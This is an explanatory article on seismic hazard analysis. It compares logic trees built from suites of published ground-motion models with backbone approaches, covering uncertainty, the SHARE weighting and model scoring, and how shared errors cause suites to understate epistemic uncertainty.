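# Backbone ground-motion models versus suites of published models in seismic logic trees

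## Ground-motion models and logic trees in seismic hazard analysis

Probabilistic seismic hazard analysis is the standard method for estimating how often the ground at a site will shake harder than a given level. Engineers use the results to choose how much shaking a building, dam or nuclear power plant must withstand. The calculation needs a model of where earthquakes can occur, how large they can be and how often they happen. It also needs a ground-motion model, an equation that uses an earthquake's magnitude, its distance from the site and the ground conditions to give the median shaking at the site and the scatter around that median. Older papers call this a ground-motion prediction equation, or GMPE.

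Nobody knows exactly which ground-motion model is right for a region, because large earthquakes are rare, instruments have recorded strong shaking for less than a century, and researchers fit different equations even to the same recordings. Hazard analysts therefore run the calculation for several alternatives and weight the results, using a branching diagram called a logic tree. For decades they put several published models on the branches. Many now take one model, the "backbone", and make the other branches by scaling it up and down. The two methods can give different amounts of uncertainty for the same site, and that uncertainty affects the shaking that engineers design for.

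### Predicting the shaking from one earthquake

The simplest measure of shaking is peak ground acceleration, the largest absolute value on a record of the ground's acceleration over time. Analysts usually express it as a fraction of g, the acceleration of gravity. But a structure responds most to shaking near its own natural period of vibration, which for a reinforced-concrete building is very roughly a tenth of a second per storey (Bommer, 2022, *Earthquake hazard and risk analysis for natural and induced seismicity*). Spectral acceleration accounts for this period. It is the peak response of a simple oscillator with a chosen natural period and fixed damping (usually 5% of critical) when the recorded motion shakes its base. The value at 1 second is a rough guide to how strongly a ten-storey building would respond.

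Two sites at the same distance from the same earthquake can shake very differently. Baker (2015), in *Introduction to Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, plots recordings from the 1999 Chi-Chi earthquake in Taiwan. Between 1 and 3 km from the rupture, the spectral acceleration at 1 second ranged from 0.15 g to more than 1 g. A ground-motion model has to describe this scatter as well as the middle of it, so its output is a probability distribution:

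ln Y = μ + εσ

Here Y is the shaking, μ is the predicted mean of its natural logarithm for the given magnitude, distance and site, σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm, and ε is the number of standard deviations by which a particular motion lies above or below the prediction. The logarithms closely follow a normal distribution, so Y is approximately lognormal, with median exp(μ). Bommer puts the 84th-percentile motion (ε = 1) at 80 to 100% above the median, which corresponds to a σ of about 0.6 to 0.7. Larger datasets and more elaborate equations have not reduced σ much.

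The chance that one earthquake of magnitude m at distance r produces shaking above some level y follows directly:

P(Y > y | m, r) = 1 − Φ[(ln y − μ) / σ]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

### The hazard curve

Bommer gives an example simple enough to work by hand. The new Pacific locks on the Panama Canal lie less than a kilometre from a fault that produces a magnitude 7 earthquake about every 600 years. Half of those earthquakes will shake the site harder than the median prediction, so shaking above the median occurs about once in 1,200 years. Only 6% of the earthquakes will exceed the motion with a return period of 10,000 years. That motion is 1.55 standard deviations above the median and at least 2.5 times as strong. Plotting the yearly rate of exceedance against the level of shaking gives the hazard curve for the site.

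Most sites have many possible earthquakes around them. The analyst adds up their contributions, and Stafford (2015), in *Variability and Uncertainty in Empirical Ground-Motion Prediction*, writes the sum for a single source as

λ(Y > y) = ν Σ P(Y > y | m, r) P(m, r)

where λ is the yearly rate of exceeding y, ν is the yearly rate of earthquakes above some minimum magnitude, and the sum runs over all combinations of magnitude and distance. The magnitudes usually follow the Gutenberg–Richter relation, under which earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each unit of magnitude. In Baker's worked source, with magnitudes between 5 and 8, about 44% of the earthquakes fall between 5.0 and 5.25 and only 0.4% between 7.0 and 7.25. The smaller ones still matter. Because there are so many of them, some will produce shaking far above their own median, and at some sites these contribute as much to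 the hazard as the rare large events do.

The engineer chooses an acceptable yearly rate of exceedance and reads the design value off the hazard curve. Return periods are usually 475 to 2,475 years for ordinary buildings and 10,000 to 100,000 years for nuclear plants. On logarithmic axes, a hazard curve is close to a straight line over a limited range, so the rate of exceeding a shaking level y is roughly proportional to y to the power −k. Douglas reports in *Capturing geographically-varying uncertainty in earthquake ground motion models* that the slope k is generally between 1, in areas of low seismicity, and 4, in areas of high seismicity. With a slope of 3, a 10% increase in the shaking from every earthquake raises the yearly rate of exceeding a fixed level by about a third.

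### Aleatory variability and epistemic uncertainty

The sum includes the scatter σ, which analysts call aleatory variability and treat as random. It would remain even with a perfect estimate of the median, and it affects the shape of the single hazard curve that the sum produces. Uncertainty about the median is epistemic, meaning that it comes from lack of knowledge and more data could reduce it. The true μ for a region might be 20% higher than the model predicts in every earthquake, which would put the whole hazard curve in the wrong place. Analysts keep this uncertainty outside the sum by repeating the calculation with each alternative for the median, which gives a family of hazard curves.

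The division between aleatory variability and epistemic uncertainty is partly a modelling choice. Stafford shows this by fitting a series of increasingly complex equations to 2,406 recordings. Adding distance to an equation that had only magnitude removed a large part of the scatter, and so did separating aftershocks from mainshocks, so part of the apparent randomness came from missing variables. The US National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty* makes a similar point about earthquake sources. An analyst can represent earthquakes in the eastern United States as random events spread evenly over a zone, or as the product of an unknown number of faults with unknown positions. The mean hazard is about the same in both models because the total uncertainty is the same, but in the second, far more of that uncertainty is epistemic and the family of hazard curves is much wider.

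### A logic tree with three branches

A logic tree divides into branches wherever the analyst is unsure which model or parameter value to use. Each branch carries one of the alternatives and a weight, and the weights at each division add up to 1. Each path through the tree gives one hazard curve, whose weight is the product of the weights along the path. Four successive divisions with two branches each give 16 curves. Trees for nuclear sites often have hundreds or thousands of paths.

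The table below uses invented numbers for a much smaller tree in which only the median shaking is uncertain. For every earthquake, the high branch predicts 1.5 times the middle branch's value, and the low branch predicts the middle value divided by 1.5. The hazard curve has a slope of k = 3.

| Branch (invented example) | Median shaking, relative to middle | Weight | Exceedances of 0.2 g per 1,000 years |
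|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.67 | 0.2 | 0.296 |
| Middle | 1.00 | 0.6 | 1.000 |
| High | 1.50 | 0.2 | 3.375 |

The mean hazard is the weighted average of the rates, 0.2 × 0.296 + 0.6 × 1.000 + 0.2 × 3.375 = 1.334 exceedances per 1,000 years. This is a third higher than the middle branch's rate, although the other two branches are symmetric around it on a logarithmic scale. With a slope of 3, raising the median by a factor of 1.5 increases the rate far more than lowering it by the same factor reduces it. The high branch, with a weight of 0.2, contributes half of the mean.

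To find the fractiles, the analyst ranks the branches by rate and adds up their weights, reaching 0.2 after the low branch, 0.8 after the middle one and 1.0 after the high one. The median (50th percentile) hazard is 1.000 per 1,000 years, the 16th percentile is 0.296 and the 84th is 3.375. These percentiles measure confidence in the hazard estimate and are separate from the percentiles of shaking in a single earthquake, which depend on σ.

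If the analyst had chosen branches only 10% apart, multiplying and dividing by 1.1, the 16th-to-84th-percentile range would shrink to 0.75–1.33 exceedances per 1,000 years. The mean would also drop, from 1.334 to 1.016, although the best estimate and all the weights are unchanged.

The result depends on whether the analyst averages exceedance rates or levels of shaking. Standard practice, which Bommer recommends, is to average the rates at a fixed level of shaking. In the first version of the example, the mean hazard curve then reaches one exceedance per 1,000 years at 0.220 g. Averaging the three branches' shaking at that rate would give 0.207 g.

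Most users need only the mean hazard curve, but some also need the fractiles. For example, the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation expects the hazard at nuclear sites to be expressed as the ground motion whose 84th-percentile exceedance rate is one in 10,000 per year. Moving epistemic uncertainty into σ would leave the mean hazard roughly unchanged but would probably underestimate this 84th-percentile motion.

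Experts have argued over what the weights mean. Everyone treats them as probabilities when computing means and fractiles, which strictly requires the branches to be mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive. Changing the weights tends to matter less than changing the branches, at least in sizeable trees. No weighting can make up for an effect the analyst never thought of. Stafford calls this ontological uncertainty and points out that it never appears in a logic tree.

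### What the tree should capture

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives the usual statement of the aim, which is that a study should represent the centre, body and range of the technically defensible interpretations of the available data, methods and models. Douglas, Ulrich and colleagues (2014) explain these three terms in *Comparison of the Ranges of Uncertainty Captured in Different Seismic-Hazard Studies*. The centre is the best estimate, such as the ground-motion model that the analyst thinks best represents the region's median shaking. The body is the shape of the alternative interpretations of the same data. The range covers the tails, out to the limiting credible values, and the analyst may have to look at similar regions elsewhere to define them. Bommer adds that the range can extend beyond the existing data if the values remain physically possible.

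The ground-motion part of the tree must represent the centre, body and range of the shaking for each magnitude and distance that matters at the site. Data alone cannot determine that distribution. For important facilities, analysts often use the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) process, in which teams of experts with defined roles evaluate the available data and models, build the logic tree and justify it to a panel of peer reviewers.

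### How the spread raises the mean

Sigma-mu (σμ) is the weighted standard deviation, across the ground-motion branches, of the natural logarithm of median shaking. In the invented tree, the logarithms are −0.405, 0 and +0.405, and σμ is 0.26. It measures how unsure the analyst is about the median, whereas σ measures the scatter of individual motions around the median.

Douglas uses an approximation, published by Toro in 2006, for the effect of this spread on the design shaking:

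R = exp(0.5 k σμ²)

R is the ratio of the mean to the median ground motion at a given yearly rate of exceedance. Toro's formula for R assumes that the epistemic uncertainty is lognormal and that the hazard curve is a straight line on logarithmic axes. Shifting the median shaking by δ in natural logarithms then multiplies the rate of exceedance at a fixed level of shaking by exp(kδ). If δ is normally distributed around zero with standard deviation σμ, the average multiplier is exp(0.5 k²σμ²). Dividing the exponent by k converts this increase in rate to an increase in shaking at a fixed rate, which gives R = exp(0.5 kσμ²). For the three-branch tree, the formula gives R = 1.104, compared with 1.101 from the direct calculation.

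Douglas worked out the percentage increase for a range of cases:

| σμ | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.23 | 3% | 5% | 8% | 11% |
| 0.46 | 11% | 24% | 37% | 53% |
| 0.69 | 27% | 61% | 105% | 160% |

Douglas had earlier compared the medians of many published models and found that σμ ranged from 0.23 in well-studied areas such as western North America to 0.69 for the largest subduction earthquakes, which occur where one tectonic plate slides beneath another. At k = 3, the increase is about 8% when σμ is 0.23 and about 105% when it is 0.69. The difference is this large because the exponent depends on the square of σμ, so tripling σμ multiplies the exponent by nine.

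If an analyst includes too little spread, the fractiles lie too close together, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The mean hazard is also too low, which makes the design motion too weak. This second error is easy to miss because one might expect the mean to depend only on the best estimate.

Enlarging the aleatory scatter from σ₀ to σ₁, where σ₁² = σ₀² + σμ², would increase the mean hazard by the same amount. With a σ₀ of 0.65, a σμ of 0.46 has about the same effect on the mean as raising the scatter to 0.80. Moving uncertainty between the epistemic and aleatory categories therefore leaves the mean hazard nearly unchanged, but omitting it from both lowers the mean.

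The formula holds the centre of the distribution fixed. If an analyst widened the tree by adding only low branches, the centre would move down and the mean could fall. Bommer accepts that wider uncertainty can lower the estimated shaking in theory, but finds that in practice it tends to raise it. The effect also tends to grow at long return periods. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas (2026), in *Comparison of epistemic uncertainty captured in probabilistic seismic hazard assessments*, note that the mean hazard curve often starts near the median and climbs towards about the 84th percentile as the shaking gets rarer. They compared thirty site studies, nearly all for nuclear facilities. They estimated σμ by applying Toro's formula in reverse to the published hazard curves, as if all the uncertainty came from the ground-motion model. Most studies had a σμ between 0.3 and 0.6, and the ratio R was generally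 between 1.0 and 1.5.

In the 1980s and early 1990s, the Electric Power Research Institute and the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory each assessed the seismic hazard at nuclear plants in the central and eastern United States. Cornell compared the results in 1992 and found that the median hazard curves at a given site were broadly similar, but Livermore's fractiles were wider, which made its mean hazard significantly higher. The sponsors then set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to find out why the studies disagreed, and it attributed most of the difference to how the two teams had organised their experts. Spread can also be excessive. Among the thirty studies, Livermore's assessment for the Vogtle plant in Georgia is the clearest high outlier, with a standard deviation across its hazard results roughly double the average.

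## Building a logic tree from published models

The earliest logic tree with ground-motion branches that Bommer knows of, by Coppersmith and Youngs, had two such branches, each with a published model and half the weight. Later trees had more branches, but analysts still filled them the same way.

The literature offers far more models than a logic tree can include. Douglas's 2008 catalogue listed over 250. *Criteria for Selecting and Adjusting Ground-Motion Models for Specific Target Regions* (Cotton, Scherbaum and colleagues, 2006) sets out a procedure for reducing the number. The analyst starts from a comprehensive list, rejects the unsuitable models, and aims for the smallest set that still covers the shaking the region might experience.

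In *Toward a ground-motion logic tree for probabilistic seismic hazard assessment in Europe*, Delavaud, Cotton and colleagues (2012) describe in unusual detail how they built a logic tree from published models for SHARE, a European project to harmonise hazard estimates across national borders. The tree had to cover active shallow crust (as in Italy and Turkey), Mediterranean subduction zones, the stable interior of the continent, and a few special cases such as volcanoes.

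### From 250 models to a shortlist

The SHARE group began with the seven grounds for rejection that Cotton and colleagues had proposed. An analyst drops a model if:

- it comes from a clearly irrelevant tectonic setting;
- it has not appeared in an international peer-reviewed journal;
- its documentation, or that of its dataset, is inadequate;
- a more recent publication supersedes it;
- its range of frequencies does not suit engineering use;
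- its equation has an inappropriate form;
- its regression method or coefficients look unsound.

As the number of models for active shallow crust grew quickly, Bommer, Douglas and colleagues (2010) tightened the earlier selection criteria in *On the selection of ground-motion prediction equations for seismic hazard analysis*. The newer criteria favour models that cover wide ranges of magnitude, distance and period, with many earthquakes and recordings in each part of the range, so that the hazard calculation extrapolates as little as possible. The SHARE group used these criteria to find weaknesses in the models that had passed the initial screening.

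Nineteen models remained for active shallow crust, eight for subduction zones and six for stable regions. The numbers reflect where researchers have had data. Five of the six stable-region models came from eastern North America, and none of the subduction models came from Europe.

Published models differ in what they predict. An instrument records two horizontal components of motion, and some models predict their geometric mean while others predict the larger of the two. Only some models distinguish between types of faulting. Analysts have to convert the models to common definitions before combining them, and *On the use of logic trees for ground-motion prediction equations* gives procedures for the conversion.

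### Asking experts for weights

Six experts from five countries then had five weeks to propose weights. They worked separately and did not see how the models had performed against recordings. The organisers let them vary the weights with frequency, magnitude and distance, but most used the same weights for nearly all values. Switching between sets of weights would have caused a sudden jump in the hazard spectrum, the curve of design shaking against period.

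The experts disagreed about how to use weights. Some chose two to four models and gave the rest zero weight, even those they considered usable. Others kept most or all of the candidates and gave the less favoured ones weights below 0.1. Most wanted more guidance on what the weights represented and how the project would use them. They agreed that a tree for such a large area should have only two to five models per setting. They also preferred models from broad datasets to regional ones, because an equation fitted to a small dataset can reflect the peculiarities of a few earthquakes.

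### Scoring models against recordings

Meanwhile, other members of the group compared the candidates with recorded shaking. They used a score that Scherbaum, Delavaud and Riggelsen had introduced in 2009. A good model gives high probability density to the logarithms of the shaking that instruments actually recorded. The score is

LLH = −(1/N) Σ log₂ g(xᵢ)

where N is the number of recordings and g(xᵢ) is the density that the model gives to the i-th recorded value. A lower score is better. Mak, Clements and Schorlemmer (2017), in *Empirical Evaluation of Hierarchical Ground-Motion Models*, show that for a lognormal model with a constant scatter σ it reduces to

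LLH = log₂(σ√(2π)) + MSE / (2σ² ln 2)

where MSE is the mean squared difference between the predicted and recorded logarithms. Errors in the median increase the second term. A larger σ shrinks the second term but increases the first, and the score is lowest when σ² equals MSE. A modeller therefore gains nothing by overstating the scatter.

Analysts can turn the scores into weights by making each model's weight proportional to 2 to the power −LLH. Delavaud and colleagues used such weights to measure how much the data favoured a model relative to equal weighting, but advised against using them in a logic tree. *Seismic hazard assessment for Guinea, West Africa* nevertheless weighted two branches this way, using scores calculated at five distances between 50 and 200 km.

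One problem with doing this is that the score is an average, so the weights don't reflect how many recordings there were. Suppose two models both have the correct σ of 0.65, but one has the correct median and the other predicts 22% too much shaking everywhere. With a large sample, their expected scores are 1.43 and 1.49, which give weights of 0.51 and 0.49. Yet 100 independent recordings would typically favour the correct model by more than 100 to 1.

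### The European tree

For active shallow crust, the group could test fourteen models. It used 1,533 recordings from Europe and its surroundings, mainly from Turkey and from earthquakes of magnitude 4 to 7. It also used 1,755 recordings from elsewhere, mainly from the United States and Taiwan and from earthquakes of magnitude 6 to 8. The table gives the results for seven of the models, named after their developers. The last column gives each model's weight in the final tree for periods up to 3 seconds.

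| Model | Main source of its data | Rank, European recordings | Rank, other recordings | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bindi et al. 2010 | Italy | 1 | 7 | – |
| Cauzzi and Faccioli 2008 | Worldwide | 2 | 9 | 0.35 |
| Cotton et al. 2008 | Japan | 3 | 13 | – |
| Akkar and Bommer 2010 | Europe and Middle East | 4 | 1 | 0.35 |
| Zhao et al. 2006 | Japan | 6 | 10 | 0.10 |
| Chiou and Youngs 2008 | California and Taiwan | 7 | 2 | 0.20 |
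| Boore and Atkinson 2008 | California and Taiwan | 11 | 3 | – |

The rankings depend heavily on which recordings are used. The Japanese model by Cotton and others ranked third on one set and second to last on the other. Boore and Atkinson's model was one of only two that all six experts had chosen, but it ranked eleventh on the European recordings and was not included in the tree. The group gave the largest weights to the two models with support from both the experts and the data.

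For subduction zones, the experts' choices conflicted with the data. The only model that every expert chose, a worldwide one by Atkinson and Boore, ranked last of six when tested against the 65 available recordings, all from earthquakes beneath Greece. The group kept it with a weight of 0.2. The group gave 0.4 to Zhao and others' model, which both the experts' choices and the data supported, and 0.2 each to two more. Sixty-five recordings from one region are weak evidence for dropping a model, but the final weights were still a compromise between the experts' choices and the scores.

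Stable regions had no suitable set of recordings, so the group could not test any models there. For the ancient rock of the Baltic shield, it gave equal weights to two North American models. Most of northern Europe lies on younger continental crust, and nobody knew whether shaking there would resemble shaking in a shield or in the Mediterranean. The group therefore combined the two North American models with three from active regions and gave each of the five a weight of 0.2.

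This was a reasonable way to represent uncertainty about the setting, and it gave the tree a more diverse set of models than either setting alone would have. But the equal weights also imply a 60% probability that northern Europe behaves like an active region and a 40% probability that it behaves like a shield. Those figures come from the number of models chosen for each setting. If the group had kept two active-region models instead of three, the split would have been even, though the geology would have been the same.

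### Why the scores are less certain than they look

Recordings from the same earthquake are not independent, so a test on 1,500 recordings is less decisive than it sounds. Some earthquakes radiate more energy than others of the same magnitude, which raises the shaking at every site around them. Modern ground-motion models therefore split the scatter into a part that all sites share in a given earthquake and a part that differs from site to site. The usual log-likelihood score is calculated without this split, as if every recording were independent.

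Mak and colleagues constructed examples to show the consequences. In one, four earthquakes produced 50 recordings, and the model under test was exactly right. The model's total score was 45.3 when most of the recordings came from the two most unusual earthquakes, and 39.3 when most came from the two more typical ones. The scores differed only because the instruments were in different places. A version of the score that accounts for the correlation gave 38.8 and 38.5 for the same two cases.

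The usual score can also favour the wrong model. In another example, 50 of 80 recordings came from a single earthquake with unusually strong shaking. A model that overpredicted everything by about 19% scored 68.3, against 72.6 for the correct model (lower is better). The corrected score put the correct model ahead, but only by 61.2 to 61.5, so the data barely distinguished the two. Real datasets can be unbalanced too. The 2008 database of the Next Generation Attenuation (NGA) project covers more than 160 earthquakes, but 15% of its recordings come from the Chi-Chi earthquake.

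To measure how much a ranking depends on chance, Mak and colleagues resampled whole earthquakes, keeping each one's recordings together, and rescored the models each time. They tested four NGA models from 2008 against peak ground accelerations from 13 later earthquakes. Chiou and Youngs' model scored best in 94% of the resampled datasets, but weights based on the ordinary score ranged only from 0.22 to 0.27. The choice of method alone can therefore determine whether an analyst weights four models almost equally or relies almost entirely on one.

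Developers may also have fitted a model to the same recordings used to test it. In *Measuring the Performance of Ground-Motion Models*, Mak, Cotton and Schorlemmer (2017) compared a 1997 model with the 2008 model that replaced it. On recordings from before 1997, many of which had been used to develop the older model, the older model performed better in about 86% of resampled datasets. On recordings that neither model had used, the newer model performed better in over 90%. Much of SHARE's non-European set came from the NGA database, which Chiou and Youngs and Boore and Atkinson had used to develop their models, so those models' high ranks on that set partly reflect their fit to data used in developing them.

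### Small, distant earthquakes

Even a large set of independent recordings may lack the kind of earthquake that matters for design. In seismically quiet regions, nearly all local recordings come from small or distant earthquakes, but a nuclear plant must withstand a large one nearby.

Two models can fit the same local recordings of small or distant earthquakes equally well and still disagree about a magnitude 7 earthquake 10 km away. A magnitude 5 earthquake typically breaks a few kilometres of fault, while a magnitude 7 earthquake breaks several tens of kilometres. A site beside the larger rupture is close to only part of it, and waves from the rest travel further and arrive at other times, so they add less to the peak. Shaking therefore grows more slowly with magnitude among large earthquakes than among small ones, and recordings of small ones do not show where the growth slows or by how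 much. Recordings of distant earthquakes are similarly limited as a guide to shaking nearby, because shaking at 150 km depends strongly on how much energy the rock absorbs along the way, which matters far less at 10 km.

Cotton and colleagues chose west-central Europe as their example partly because it raises this problem, and they warned against extrapolating from small magnitudes to large ones. The SHARE tests are consistent with the warning. The NGA models predicted the dataset with larger earthquakes better than they predicted the European dataset, though the use of some of the same data to develop the models may account for some of the difference.

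In many active parts of Europe, nearby earthquakes of magnitude 4.5 to 5.5 control the short-period hazard at a return period of 475 years. Local recordings of these earthquakes at short distances therefore test ground-motion models under the conditions that matter for ordinary building codes. They provide much weaker evidence about the rarer, larger earthquakes that can dominate the hazard at longer return periods.

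For these reasons, Bommer considers it futile to search for a fully objective, data-driven way to choose and weight models. Recordings can inform the weights, but experts also have to use their judgement. Bommer rejects the complaint that this amounts to gut feeling, since experts should be able to defend their reasoning from evidence to conclusion.

### What a weight is the probability of

The hazard calculation uses the weight of 0.35 on Akkar and Bommer's model as a probability, so the weight must be the probability of some statement. Probability theory justifies this use if the weights are the probabilities of a set of statements of which exactly one is true. The branches must therefore be mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive. Bommer and Scherbaum (2008), in *The Use and Misuse of Logic Trees in Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, doubted that real trees can meet either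 requirement.

Published models are not exhaustive, because the true median shaking in a region may match none of the equations that researchers have written. They are mutually exclusive only in the literal sense that two different equations cannot both be exactly right. No analyst believes that any of them is exactly right. An analyst can believe that a model roughly predicts the shaking in a region, but two similar models can both be roughly right.

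Models built from overlapping data are often similar, which is why Douglas expects them to fail the condition. Suppose an analyst gives a third of the weight to each of three models, and two of them come from nearly the same recordings and make nearly the same predictions. Those predictions then carry two-thirds of the weight. The SHARE group left a 2005 European model out of its final tree because it resembled Akkar and Bommer's, and left out one of the North American models because it resembled another. Partial overlap is harder to correct than near-duplication because no rule converts shared data into a reduction in weight.

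Many analysts have weighted the models in a logic tree by scoring each one separately for quality and then rescaling the scores to add up to 1. Scherbaum and Kühn objected in 2011 that rescaling does not make the scores probabilities. They proposed assigning the weights in sequence, so that if the first of three models gets 0.6, the other two share the remaining 0.4. Analysts then have to compare the models with one another, but the tree still omits any possibility that the published models missed.

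Musson (2012), in *On the nature of logic trees in probabilistic seismic hazard assessment*, argued that the axioms of probability are an obstacle only if a branch represents a model as being true. A weight can instead be the probability that a model is the best one available. Barring ties, exactly one model in any set is the best, so the branches are mutually exclusive and exhaustive. *Handling Uncertainty in Models of Seismic and Postseismic Hazards* describes a similar defence by Marzocchi and Jordan.

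Bommer replied in 2012 that if a region had only one model, that model would certainly be the best available, so its weight would be 1 and the tree would show no epistemic uncertainty. Douglas adds that the uncertainty in such a region may well be high, since a single model often means there were too few data to build more.

The reply shows that Musson's reading, even if it is consistent, does not address the engineer's question. The fractiles of such a tree express doubt about which model is best, but not about how far the best model might be from the truth. The same problem can arise with several models. Mak and colleagues designed their resampling weights to match Musson's definition, and one of the four NGA models received a weight of 0.94. A tree that used these weights would have almost no spread, even though 13 earthquakes are too few to establish the median shaking. Mak and colleagues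 note that analysts seldom rely on one model, whatever the data show.

In *Challenges of Building Logic Trees for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, Bommer treats the branches and weights together as an approximation to a continuous distribution. On this view, the whole set must give sensible probabilities to different levels of shaking, but no single branch needs to be true or best. Those probabilities are difficult to check when the weights are assigned to models rather than to levels of shaking.

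### From weights on models to weights on shaking

This example uses a tree with two invented models for a magnitude 6.5 earthquake. Both predict a median of 0.10 g at 30 km. Shaking is inversely proportional to distance to the power 1.5 in model A and to distance in model B. The table gives their predictions and the resulting σμ with equal weights and with a weight of 0.8 on model A.

| Distance (invented example) | Model A | Model B | σμ, equal weights | σμ, 0.8 on A |
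|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 0.52 g | 0.30 g | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| 30 km | 0.10 g | 0.10 g | 0 | 0 |
| 100 km | 0.016 g | 0.030 g | 0.30 | 0.24 |

At 30 km the two curves happen to cross, so the spread is zero whatever the weights. Taken at face value, the tree implies complete certainty about the median at 30 km and considerable doubt at 10 km, even though nothing special is known about shaking at 30 km.

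The weights can also have unintended effects. Increasing model A's weight from 0.5 to 0.8 raises the centre of the distribution by 18% at 10 km and lowers it by 17% at 100 km. An analyst who does this because A has good near-source data also reduces the predicted shaking far away. Separate weights for each distance would avoid this, but they would bring back the steps that the SHARE experts wanted to avoid and would not correct the spread at 30 km.

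Real models behave the same way, with more variables. Bommer plots the medians of three published models that shared a logic tree, for magnitudes 5.5 and 7.5 and several oscillator frequencies. All three converge at certain combinations of magnitude and distance. An analyst can't tell from the list of models and weights what such a tree implies about the shaking, and has to plot the predictions for every magnitude, distance and period that matters.

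Testing the weights is no substitute for checking the choice of models. Delavaud and colleagues tried six alternative sets of weights for active shallow crust. The hazard changed by 5 to 10% on average for an area of scattered earthquakes and by 5 to 15% for a single fault, although some models differed from each other by about 30% and 60%, respectively. This fits the usual pattern, in which the weights matter less than the choice of branches. But reweighting can only move the result within the range that the chosen models span. Where the models agree, the result will hardly change, and it will look stable even if all of them are wrong in the same direction.

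## Whether and why published models understate the uncertainty

A suite of published models understates the uncertainty when its σμ is smaller than the likely distance between the centre of the suite and the true median shaking. σμ measures only how much the models disagree, so it leaves out any error they share. How much it leaves out depends on how much the models have in common.

### Where shared errors come from

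In 2014, the NGA-West2 project published five ground-motion models for shallow earthquakes in active regions. The five teams worked from one database of 21,336 recordings of 600 earthquakes, and each chose its own subset. *Comparison of NGA-West2 GMPEs* (Gregor, Abrahamson and colleagues, 2014) reports that four of the teams each used more than 12,000 recordings from more than 300 earthquakes, while the fifth used more than 7,000 recordings from 160 earthquakes.

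The overlap matters most for large earthquakes, because there are so few. The database contained only 15 earthquakes of magnitude 7.2 or more (Douglas and Boore, 2018), and these supplied 1,224 recordings. If the average strength of shaking varies from one such earthquake to another with a standard deviation of 0.35 in natural logarithms, the average of 15 earthquakes has a standard error of 0.09, however many instruments recorded each one. If those 15 happened to produce unusually weak shaking for their magnitude, every model that relied on them will predict too little shaking.

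The teams also held many workshops at which they presented results and discussed the strengths and weaknesses of individual models. Such discussion catches mistakes, so some of the resulting agreement reflects better models. But it can also lead a team to drop a defensible choice because the others made a different one. Petersen and others, who prepared the 2014 US national hazard model, thought that similar data, similar methods and considerable interaction had made the five models too alike, and they added branches to compensate. The developers also thought that each model's median needed additional epistemic uncertainty, as Al Atik and Youngs (2014) report in *Epistemic uncertainty for NGA-West2 models*.

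Similar equations also produce similar predictions, especially where data are too sparse to correct them. In all five models, short-period shaking near the fault levels off as magnitude increases. All five describe the ground mainly by the average speed of shear waves in the top 30 metres. Two relied partly on the same computer simulations of how soil responds to strong shaking. Foulser-Piggott, Stafford and Ochieng (2012), in *Quantifying the epistemic uncertainty in ground-motion maps*, argue that analysts use several models to cover uncertainty about the choice of equation and database. When the equations follow the same theory and the datasets are similar, the suite probably understates that uncertainty.

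A single decision about data processing can have the same effect. Filtering out noise leaves fewer usable recordings at long periods, and Chiou and Youngs inferred that the remaining recordings over-represent strong shaking. They corrected for this, so their model predicts less shaking than the others at periods above about 5 seconds. In *Construction of a Ground-Motion Logic Tree through Host-to-Target Region Adjustments*, Boore, Youngs and colleagues (2022) note that one could regard three of the other models as not independent on this point, since they used similar data without the correction. Weighting these three and the Chiou and Youngs model equally would give the uncorrected prediction three-quarters of the weight. Boore and colleagues suggest one half as a default and accept that there is a case for less.

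Even a model with a sound equation has statistical error, because its coefficients are estimated from a limited sample. Developers usually publish the best-fitting coefficients without this error. Foulser-Piggott and colleagues estimated it for their own model of Arias intensity, a measure of shaking that adds up the squared acceleration over a whole record. They drew many sets of coefficients that were statistically consistent with the data and calculated the median shaking from each set. These medians varied most for large, close earthquakes and for soft soil.

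Douglas collected similar estimates for other models. Within the well-recorded range of magnitude and distance, the standard error of the median was about 0.1 in natural log units. It increased above magnitude 7, and for the most poorly constrained models it approached 0.3 at the edges of their range. Teams that share a dataset also share most of its sampling error, so an analyst cannot see that error from their best estimates alone. If the teams had used separate datasets, sampling error would have made their predictions differ, and a suite would have shown some of it.

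Finally, there may be no model for conditions that nobody has recorded. Of the 300 earthquakes used to develop Chiou and Youngs' model, only eight were on normal faults, which form where the crust is being pulled apart. Many regions have no recordings of strong shaking from any kind of fault, so analysts must borrow models from elsewhere and hope that these span the possibilities. Douglas found that moderate earthquakes in Italy shook the ground less on average than a pan-European model predicted, and those in Greece shook it more, so a region without recordings could be like either country or neither.

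### Why the errors disappear from the spread

A short calculation shows how much of the uncertainty a suite can hide. For one magnitude, distance and site, let μ be the true logarithm of the median shaking, and let model i predict μ + eᵢ. Suppose that the errors eᵢ average zero over the possibilities, that each has variance τ², and that every pair has correlation ρ. If the n models have equal weights, the variance across the branches is

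V = (1/n) Σ (eᵢ − ē)² = (1/n) Σ eᵢ² − ē²

where ē is the average of the models' errors. The true value μ has cancelled out, because every prediction contains it. The expected value of the first term on the right is τ². To find the second, expand ē² into n² products of errors, divided by n². Of these products, n are squares with expected value τ², and the other n(n − 1) pair different models and have expected value ρτ². Therefore

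E[ē²] = τ² [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

and subtracting this from τ² gives

E[V] = τ² (1 − ρ)(n − 1) / n

The factor (1 − ρ) removes the error that the models share, and adding models does not change this factor. The factor (n − 1)/n is the usual reduction from measuring spread around the average of a small sample, and the reduction becomes negligible as models are added.

The table applies these formulas to invented values, with τ = 0.4 throughout. "Visible spread" is the square root of E[V], the σμ that an analyst would typically calculate from the tree. The last column is the square root of E[ē²], the typical distance between the centre of the tree and the truth.

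| Correlation ρ (illustrative) | Visible spread, 5 models | Visible spread, unlimited models | Typical error of the 5-model average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.39 |

If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.8, five models show a spread of about 0.16, but their average is typically wrong by 0.37. Adding infinitely many models with the same correlation would raise the spread only to 0.18. For a hazard curve with a slope of 3, Toro's formula gives a mean design shaking 4% above the median if σμ is 0.16 and 22% above if σμ is 0.37.

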